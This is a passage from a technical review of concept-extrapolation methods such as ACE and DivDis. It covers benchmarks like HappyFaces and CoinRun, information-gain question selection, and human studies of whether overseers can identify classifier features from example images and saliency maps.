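The company Aligned AI has worked on concept extrapolation, its term for the problem of taking a concept that a system learned in a narrow setting and extending it correctly to new situations. Its approach is to generate the possible extensions first and then find out which one people want.

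In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created the tank fable. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it separated those pictures perfectly. They then ranked 30 pictures from a less biased set by how confidently the classifier called them tanks. Most of the pictures at the "tank" end had no tank in them.

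Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels. To show how the two differed, the researchers picked the unlabelled picture that the first classifier most strongly classified as a tank and the second as a forest, and another for which the reverse was true. If one classifier uses brightness and the other uses tanks, these should be a bright, empty forest and a tank in poor light. Leask and colleagues thought these two pictures were enough to tell which classifier was right.

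But they already knew the answer and didn't test the pictures on anyone else. Their account gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told to expect them in a forthcoming paper.

Aligned AI also released a benchmark called HappyFaces. Its labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". Some of the unlabelled images mix the two. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. The overseer should then need to answer only one question, whether a smiling face marked "SAD" is happy or sad. The answer shows which classifier they mean, so they don't have to label every mixed image.

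The benchmark measures only whether both classifiers exist, and nobody put the single question to a person. The score is the average of the two classifiers' accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Two copies of the word classifier would score 75%, because one would always be right and the other, standing in for the expression classifier, would be right half the time. The company's own method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled images were mixed.

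Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the approach to a video game. In training, the coin that earns the reward always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the rewards equally well. The researchers then placed coins at random in 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
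| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal selected as correct | 71.70% |

The two agents in the lower rows used Aligned AI's method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE explored 50 levels of the new kind without receiving any rewards and produced two hypotheses about the goal. The system could show an overseer an image of a high-reward situation for each hypothesis, and the overseer would pick one. The last two rows show that having the answer improved the result by about 6 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues describe what an overseer would choose but report no test with users, and they call the algorithm proprietary.

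Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE trains its heads to fit the labels, finds the unlabelled images on which the heads already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those images alone. The designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images on which the intended and spurious rules disagree. The mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio that Benoit and colleagues used.

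ACE's accuracy depends on the choice of bound. Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% beat DivDis and D-BAT when the true mix rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate by raising the bound until the loss on held-out data rises noticeably. They decided how large a rise counts by using the true mix rates and test results, which a real user wouldn't have.

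On the original Waterbirds data, where a few training images are mismatched, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with the 50% bound and 67.7% for DivDis, a difference well within the variation between runs. The improvement was clearer in the other head, which identified the background correctly for 90.7% of images with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. This could make a question easier to answer, because if the rejected head follows a mix of scenery and other cues, the images on which the heads disagree may have nothing obvious in common.

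Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match heads to features, so they did not test whether overseers would find the questions easier. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree based on something unrelated to the task, in which case the most extreme images would show a difference that nobody had in mind.

### Informative questions and answerable ones

All these methods pick images from an existing collection. A learner can also create its own images, which is very efficient for some purposes. For example, it could create a series that gradually turns a clear "5" into a clear "7", then ask about the middle image, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Each question halves the range, so ten questions can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the series (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

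People can be inconsistent when they answer such questions. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe Lang and Baum's attempt to use an algorithm of this kind on handwritten digits. Lang and Baum reported in 1992 that it typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7". People answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed. Better pictures might not have solved the problem, because, as Angluin and colleagues note, psychologists have found that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

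Angluin and colleagues studied learners that accept "I don't know" as an answer. In one version, the final rule may label those inputs either way, on the reasoning that if a person can't classify a blur, it doesn't matter how the rule classifies it. This is reasonable for a blur between two digits but less reasonable for a duck in a forest, because the bird rule and the background rule would label every such picture differently.

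Choosing from real photographs avoids most meaningless blurs, but a real photograph can still be hard to label. The DivDis ranking doesn't account for this. If the heads disagree confidently about a bird half hidden in reeds, that picture goes to the top of the list, even if the overseer can't tell what it is.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem for robots that learn what people want by showing them two possible movements and asking which they prefer. Its example is a robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one the person wants. If the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

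Their solution is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_ω[ H(q | ω, Q) ]

Q is the question, q is the answer, and ω is what the person wants. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, defined as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew what the person wanted, averaged over the things the person might want. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the system can't predict.

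The same formula works for label queries. Suppose the bird rule and the background rule are equally likely to be the intended one, and consider three pictures with invented answer probabilities:

| Picture | Chance of "waterbird" if the bird is intended | Chance of "waterbird" if the background is intended | First term | Second term | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 bits |
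| Dim shape at the edge of a marsh | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |
| Duck in a bamboo forest | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 bits |

The system can predict the answer for the duck on the lake, so asking about it provides no information. For the other two pictures, the system assigns both answers equal probability. Asking about the dim shape is nearly useless, though, because the overseer would mostly be guessing. Asking about the duck in the forest is about a hundred times as informative.

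Uncertainty sampling resembles using only the first term, which can't distinguish between the last two pictures. Bıyık and colleagues found the same flaw in volume removal, a popular robotics method that favours questions expected to rule out the most possibilities. They proved that showing the person two identical movements gets the highest possible score under volume removal and the lowest under information gain.

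To estimate the probabilities, they assume that people choose between movements A and B with

P(A) = e^{R(A)} / ( e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)} )

where R is how much the person values each movement. If the values are equal, the choice is a coin toss, and as the gap grows the choice becomes nearly certain. The system can also subtract a cost for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. With a cost of 0.1 bits, it would ask about the duck in the forest but neither of the other pictures.

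This work included real people, unlike the experiments on image classifiers. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. In each task, they answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart in the information-gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions.

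People in the study found the questions easier, but there was no independent record of what each participant wanted, so their mistakes couldn't be counted. The error figures come from simulated users, who made fewer errors when the system chose questions by information gain. These simulated users answered according to the same formula the system used to predict their answers, and real people may not follow it.

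Again using simulated users, Bıyık and colleagues also tested a scoring term that favours pairs of movements differing mainly in one feature. For a classifier, an equivalent pair might be two photographs of the same duck, one on a lake and one in a forest.

An estimate of information gain is only as accurate as the answer probabilities it is based on. The system assumes that overseers give the answer that matches their intention for 95% of pictures like the duck in the forest. If they did so for only 60%, each answer would provide 0.03 bits of information rather than 0.71. The system would still rank that picture first and would greatly overestimate what it had learned from the reply.

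## Can people recognise a feature from example images?

Choosing between rows of example photographs, one row per rule, is harder than labelling a single duck because the overseer has to work out what the photographs in each row have in common. Several teams have tested how well people do similar tasks, using real participants rather than dataset labels.

Most of these experiments asked people what a model responds to, not what they wanted it to respond to. The experiments therefore test the first two steps of a sound answer, which are seeing a difference and tying it to a feature. They don't test the third, which is judging whether that feature is the one the person meant.

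### Matching photographs to a pattern

In the easiest version of the task, people choose between images and don't have to name the feature. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet, an image network with thousands of units. Each unit produces a number that rises when a certain pattern, such as stripes or part of an object, appears in the image. For each unit tested, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose which would activate the unit strongly, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

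Ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of images shown. Participants were right 73% of the time after seeing one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time after seeing nine from each extreme of activation. Showing the overseer only one picture for each rule therefore probably reduces accuracy. People who knew this type of network well did no better than people who didn't, so the overseer may not need to be an expert in machine learning.

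In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task online with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

These figures come from the easiest possible trials, because the two test photographs were from the extremes of a very large collection. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran trials with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than almost every other image. Accuracy fell sharply for both networks tested, and with synthetic images it fell nearly to chance. The same problem could affect the proposal by Leask and colleagues to show the overseer the pictures on which two classifiers disagree most. An overseer might easily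 tell those pictures apart and still have little idea how either classifier treats an ordinary photograph.

The scores also overstate how well people understood the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran the same task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another because they could still work out what the unit doesn't respond to. If the least activating photographs show corn, for example, a test photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice.

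Ruling out the wrong option works when one of the two displayed rules is right, but fails when both are wrong. For example, if an overseer meant the bird but sees one row sorted by water and another by image brightness, they could reject water and choose brightness.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong picture. Participants studied nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it appeared, along with one synthetic image. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear, or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six image models. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, depending on the model. Models that performed better at other tasks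 didn't have more recognisable features.

Confidence was a poor guide when comparing models. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from a model called DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but those descriptions agreed with one another less than for any other model, and their clicks scored lowest. Confidence was more useful within a single network. For almost all the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with photographs, people were right more often when they said they were confident.

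People can match images correctly without identifying the feature the images are meant to show. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the photographs that most activate a unit for feathers will probably all show birds. A person looking at them can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky, but could still match new photographs perfectly, because the new ones with feathers also have beaks. Example images can therefore reproduce the ambiguity that the question was supposed to remove. To find out whether people can separate the features, researchers need images in which each feature varies independently.

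### Picking out the features a classifier uses

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made such images with a program that draws two kinds of imaginary animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs sits towards the middle of the body in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. Some animals have legs so close to the boundary between these positions that the animal could be either kind.

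The researchers planted two spurious features, colour and block shape. Among animals with ambiguous legs, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, but colour gradually became random as the legs became clearer. Block shape was random among the ambiguous animals, but clear Peekies mostly had cubes and clear Stretchies mostly had rounded blocks. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

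A planted feature is useful for testing people only if the classifier uses it. Sixt and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 96.7% accuracy. To check which features it used, they changed one at a time and observed how its output changed.

| Feature | Changes that flipped the prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
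| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |
| Posture (rotation) | 3.5% | 0.00 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's score that a straight-line relationship with the feature explains. Changing the background occasionally flipped a prediction, but in no consistent direction, so its R² is close to zero. The correct answers for the experiment were that legs, colour and shape are relevant and that background and posture aren't. Shape is borderline, because changing it flipped predictions hardly more often than changing posture did.

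Each participant saw one of three displays of this classifier:

- Sorted images. Fifty images stood in five columns according to the classifier's score, from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.
- Counterfactual images. Each row showed one animal, altered step by step so that the classifier's score moved from Peeky to Stretchy.
- Concepts. Each row showed five images with highlighted regions, which marked where a concept that an algorithm had found inside the network was active.

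Participants then judged whether each of the five features was relevant to the system and justified each answer in a sentence. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. All had degrees, had watched three training videos and had passed questions about them. Sixt and colleagues excluded and replaced 145 people, for reasons such as failing the comprehension questions twice or skipping a video. Of the 240 people who finished, they analysed 192, leaving out those who pasted the same answer repeatedly or had badly misunderstood the task. The results therefore describe about half the people who started, and an untrained overseer might do worse.

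| Display | People | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 71 | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% |
| Concepts | 59 | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Tossing a coin would give an average of 50%, and calling every feature relevant would give 60%. The answer error rate (the probability that one answer is wrong) was about 19% with sorted images and 16% with counterfactual images, a difference small enough to be chance. Counterfactual images helped people find the legs and the colour, but made them worse at rejecting the background.

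People who average 80% may still pick the wrong rule, because one mistake can be enough. If people's errors on the five features were independent, about 32% of those shown sorted images would have judged all five correctly, and about 42% of those shown counterfactual images.

People shown the concept display averaged 32.2% correct according to the paper's results table, or 31.7% according to its text. Both figures are much worse than guessing, so the display must have steered people towards wrong answers. About 81% of them thought the background mattered. When most people make the same mistake, a majority vote is more likely to pick the wrong answer as more people are asked.

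### Why people missed features or saw ones that weren't there

Many people missed the colour bias when shown sorted images, and the same happened in two smaller studies. Before the main experiment, Sixt and colleagues showed sorted images to 50 people and analysed the answers of 43, of whom 49% recognised that colour mattered and 86% recognised that leg position did. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) reports an earlier test in which 30 people saw 150 images instead of 50. In that test, 83% found the leg position bias, 43% the colour bias and 47% the bias in the animals' rotation. The planted biases differed between the studies, so the comparison isn't exact, but most participants still missed the colour bias with three times as many images.

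The written justifications suggest one reason is that many participants expected every image to fit the rule and rejected a feature as soon as they found an exception. One person dismissed colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias. Others thought in terms of probability. One wrote that a Peeky "is more likely to be blue" but that this wasn't always true. Exceptions are less of a problem with counterfactual images because each row shows variations of the same animal. If its colour shifts as the score changes, it doesn't matter that some other Stretchy is blue.

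Exceptions will be common in real questions too, because heads rarely follow one feature perfectly. The background heads that Daniels and colleagues tested on Waterbirds identified the background correctly in 90.7% of images with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. If a system picked ten images at random to illustrate each head, there would be a 62% chance that at least one had the wrong background for ACE, and a 96% chance for DivDis. An overseer who rejects a feature after one exception would often conclude that these heads are unrelated to the background. A system could avoid this by showing only images that fit, but then the head would seem to follow the background more closely than it does.

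The counterfactual images caused a different mistake. The classifier's network generated them by running in reverse, turning an altered internal representation back into an image. As the animal changed from Peeky to Stretchy, the background colour also changed slightly. Sixt and colleagues measured these changes with a second network trained to estimate each feature's value. Background colour changed by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for animal colour, 0.624 for block shape and 0.662 for leg position.

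That small change in the background misled some people. In their justifications, 29 participants said the background didn't change and was therefore irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change; 12 of them decided the background was relevant, and 9 thought the change was too slight to matter. Participants who noticed the change were therefore more likely to get this question wrong. A system that generates counterfactual images for an overseer has to keep the rest of the image unchanged, or at least tell the overseer how large a change must be to count.

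The five concepts in the display correlated only loosely with the classifier's score (between 0.21 and 0.34). The display also marked regions of the image, so it couldn't separate an animal's colour, shape and legs, which all lie in the same region. One participant had expected it to highlight only the legs and the adjoining part of the spine, but it highlighted at least the whole animal in every image. In all, 38 people expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it didn't.

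Even the column labels confused some people. With sorted images, 51 participants reasoned from the classifier's certainty, usually by comparing the two outer columns with the middle one. But 14 were puzzled to find animals with perfectly clear legs in the "unsure" column. These images were evidence that something other than the legs affected the score, but the participants seem to have taken them for errors.

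Sixt and colleagues had also considered asking participants whether the classifier was fit for use, which is closer to the question an overseer would face. In pilot studies, participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. They had completed the first two steps, so any mistake was at the third. But it's hard to say whether they made one, because Peekies and Stretchies have no purpose outside the experiment and participants had little reason to think that colour shouldn't count.

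### Describing a failure in words

Participants in these experiments chose from a list of five features. An overseer may have no such list, particularly when nobody foresaw the spurious feature. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asked people to come up with the feature themselves. Two of the team, Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, had earlier worked on DivDis.

Clarify is a web tool that shows images from one class in two sets, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The user compares the sets and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". A pretrained model called CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, then divides the images into those that fit the phrase and those that don't. The tool gives the phrase a score from 0 to 1 for how well this division separates errors from correct predictions:

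score = 2 × (A − 0.5)

A is how accurately the phrase predicts whether the classifier was wrong, with equal weight given to the classifier's errors and its correct predictions. A phrase with 80% accuracy scores 0.6, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The user can then try other phrases.

To correct the classifier, Clarify uses the phrase to split the training images of that class into two parts. It then retrains the last layer to reduce the larger of the two parts' average losses. If the phrase is "forest", the classifier can no longer do well if it gets waterbirds on lakes right but the ones among trees wrong.

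The researchers recruited 26 people with some programming experience and did not require any knowledge of machine learning. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table shows the results for Waterbirds.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% |
| Clarify, average over users' best phrases | 69.8% | 84.1% |
| Clarify, best phrase from any user | 82.5% | 90.7% |
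| Clarify, a researcher's phrase | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| Group DRO, using background labels | 81.3% | 88.1% |

The 69.8% figure uses only each user's phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy. Users couldn't have known which phrase that was without retraining the classifier with each one and testing it on images with known backgrounds. An actual user would have to rely on the tool's score. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of users did no better with their best phrase than ordinary training did.

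The improvement was much larger on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% under ordinary training to about 84% with users' best phrases, although weighting the two classes equally in training already raised it to 65.8%. "Men" was a popular answer. Some users also noticed that the classifier had trouble with "dirty blonde" and bleached hair, which the researchers hadn't expected. These users had found uncertainty about which hair counts as blond, rather than a spurious feature.

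Lee, Lam and colleagues published every phrase that people entered. The 26 best ones for Waterbirds, one from each user, show how differently people described the same errors:

| What the phrase described | Users | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plants, land or the absence of water | 15 | "forest", "greenery", "no water" |
| Water or a beach | 4 | "water", "sandy beaches" |
| A kind of bird or part of one | 4 | "seagulls", "beak" |
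| Anything else | 3 | "red", a blurry picture, a bird with no head |

On this count, just over half the users named the land background or something close to it. Their other attempts varied even more, and included "eyes", "humans" and "length of leg".

Clarify can work even when the user's description is odd. It uses the phrase only to split the images into two groups, and "water" can produce much the same split as "forest" with the groups swapped. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the user understood the problem. One user's best phrase was "beak", and this person probably hadn't worked out that the classifier relied on scenery.

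A few answers may reflect the way Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset. One user wrote that the pictures "don't look like real birds", and another suspected that AI had generated them. Schuessler and colleagues drew their own animals partly because cut-and-pasted images look artificial and might confuse participants. Sixt and colleagues added that such images make people suspect the background. User results on Waterbirds may therefore not apply to ordinary photographs, where the background gives fewer hints.

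Lee, Lam and colleagues mention other problems. Some users gave answers that were too general to help, such as "the model is wrong", or repeated the name of the class. Some noticed only obvious things, like a large object. One participant said it was clear what to look for but "finding that weakness was hard".

The researchers used Clarify on ImageNet and found 31 features linked to errors, such as cars in photographs of sliding doors. Retraining with these features raised average accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7%. Retraining with keywords from an automatic method for finding such features slightly lowered accuracy on that method's own set of affected images, from 45.2% to 44.3%. This suggests that human judgement adds something, but the people using Clarify here had also designed it.

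Clarify also requires labelled errors. The tool can only sort images into right and wrong if somebody has already labelled them correctly, and it needs some images in which the spurious feature suggests the wrong label. If every background matches the bird, a classifier that relies on the background makes no errors. Whoever labels the mismatched birds has already decided whether the bird or the background should count. Users of Clarify only have to explain why the classifier failed to follow that decision.

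### Checking descriptions on new images

A description can fit the images shown and still be wrong about the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested for this by checking people's descriptions against other images. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, then searched for groups of similar images in which the network often missed the object, and each supplied 20 groups. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 groups by picking errors at random.

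Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each studied 12 groups. For each group, they saw 20 images, with the network's errors outlined in red, and described a type of image on which the network does badly. They also marked which images fitted their description and rated how hard it was to write. The students wrote 180 descriptions, three for each group.

To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find likely images, then collected up to 40 that they confirmed by hand as matches. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to score 136 of the 180 descriptions.

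The researchers also tried two other ways of scoring. In the first, they compared the matching images with all images of the object instead of a selection of typical ones. In the second, they made the same comparison but used a different search method to find the matching images.

| How the group was formed | Main score | All images of the object | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
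| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All groups | 51% | 37% | 68% |

On the main score, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Sorting the errors into groups seems to help, since the three conditions rank in the same order in every column. But the share of descriptions that were right about the model is much less certain, ranging from about a third to about two thirds depending on the choice of test images.

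The students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random groups. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in those groups, compared with about 9 in the random groups. Earlier researchers had judged such algorithms partly on whether the groups looked coherent, but Johnson and colleagues found that descriptions that fitted most of the images were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms.

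Suppose, for example, that a collection has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, and the network finds the giraffe in 160 of them, or 80%, which is also its accuracy for giraffes in general. An algorithm that looks for errors might gather 20 of these photographs, including 15 of the 40 misses. Anyone could see that "giraffes behind fences" describes all 20, yet the network has no particular trouble with fences. The algorithm chose those photographs because the network had failed on most of them, so they aren't a fair sample of the 200.

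The same risk exists when a system picks the images on which two heads disagree most. If those images all show gulls, the overseer may conclude that the heads differ over gulls, even though they differ over water and agree on most gulls.

People also read the same images differently. Johnson and colleagues asked two annotators which descriptions meant the same thing, and counted two descriptions as the same if either annotator considered them equivalent. Even by this generous standard, all three students gave the same description for just 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, they all thought one PlaneSpot group showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

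Some of this disagreement probably came from the groups of images. In a pilot study, participants who could write whatever they liked often joined two ideas with "or", such as a giraffe in silhouette or a giraffe with a striped animal. In the main study, participants were told to choose one. If a row of example images contains two patterns, two overseers with the same intention can give opposite answers because each is judging a different feature.

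Several students said they wanted to see how the network did on more images, and one wanted to search for others to see "how good my label" was. Clarify does some of this by showing how a phrase divides the images. Johnson and colleagues suggest also searching for images that contradict the user's first idea, such as photographs of giraffes behind fences in which the network found the giraffe. Most existing tools instead look for images that resemble the ones that prompted the idea, which may strengthen a mistaken belief.

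## Can people recognise a feature from saliency maps?

With example images, the overseer has to work out what the photographs have in common. A saliency map gives a more direct hint because it marks a place within a single photograph. If the marks fall on the water rather than the duck, one photograph might be enough to identify the feature. How much an overseer can learn from the map depends first on what the marks measure.

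### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a very simple classifier, whose score for a class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w_cᵀ I + b_c

I is the image written as a list of numbers, w_c is a list of weights, and b_c is a constant. A pixel with a weight of 3 raises the score by 3 for every unit of brightness, and a pixel with a weight of 0 has no effect on it. The size of the weight therefore measures the pixel's importance.

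A deep network's score isn't a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves roughly like one:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀ I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The map follows in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score of the class to be explained.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find how much the score would change if each pixel's red, green or blue value changed slightly.
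3. For each pixel, ignore the signs and keep the largest of the three numbers.

In symbols, the brightness of the map at row i and column j is

M_ij = max_r |w_ijr|

where r runs over the three colours. One backward pass through the network is enough, so the map is cheap. But it measures only the effect of very small changes, which may differ from the effect of removing the lake altogether. The third step also discards which colour mattered and whether more of it would raise or lower the score.

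Gradient maps often look like scattered dots, so researchers have tried to clean them up. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a series of images from a blank picture to the real one. The user studies below include both methods.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the network. That layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each number in feature map A^k measures how strongly one pattern, such as feathers or ripples, is present in one part of the image. The first step is to average the gradient over the grid:

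α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here y is the score of the class and Z is the number of cells in the grid, so α_k measures how much the score depends on pattern k. The second step adds up the feature maps using these weights:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k_ij )

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class. The program then stretches the grid over the photograph. In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

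An invented example with four cells and two patterns shows how two heads' maps can differ. The bird is at the top right and the lake runs along the bottom.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map for feathers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map for ripples | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM, bird head (weights 1 and −0.2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, background head (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

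For the bird head, the bottom cells have a value of −0.6 before ReLU sets them to zero. The heads in DivDis share one network body, so they start from the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. The resulting saliency maps highlight the bird for one head and the lake for the other.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested people, and found that a sharper version of their maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. That is encouraging for using the maps to compare two classifiers, but the users judged which network was better and didn't have to say which feature either one used.

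### Choosing a head by its map

Lee and colleagues suggested using Grad-CAM in the second stage of DivDis. A person would look at the region each head relies on and keep the head whose region matches the feature they mean.

This is useful because it works on ordinary training images. The heads' maps can differ even when their labels agree, so the overseer doesn't need to see a disambiguating example, although training the heads still requires unlabelled images that include some mismatches. Lee and colleagues add that a computer could compare the maps if the dataset already has outlines of the objects, but then somebody has already decided which region should count.

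They illustrated this with the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Both heads therefore gave the same label to the picture shown, but their saliency maps marked different halves of it.

An easier case would be hard to design, because even a two-cell map could distinguish the digit from the vehicle. But a duck shares its outline with the surrounding water, so a coarse map that highlights the area near that outline could indicate either. Lee and colleagues chose the head themselves and didn't show the maps to any users.

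### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence for such maps comes from real people. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

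The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME and answered the same questions. LIME approximates a complicated classifier near one input with a simple one. For a photograph, it shows the patches that count most towards the prediction.

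| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators read the answers to decide who had mentioned snow. Unlike most later studies, this one recorded separately whether people recognised the feature and whether they objected to it. After the explanations, three students still trusted the classifier but only two failed to mention snow, so at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

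The improvement is large, but the study had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs twice, and being asked the same question again may have prompted some students to look harder. Snow is also easy to name and lies around the animal rather than on it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) similarly describe the scenario as very simple, with an obvious bias, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

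Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is closer to the overseer's choice, though it used text. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned giveaways such as authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The second, for which the researchers had removed many of the giveaways, scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same tests. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' most important words side by side, up to six words from each of six posts, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment tested several versions of the display with a hundred people each, and people were good at picking the second classifier with every version. They did better when an algorithm chose posts that covered many of the important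 words than when the posts were random.

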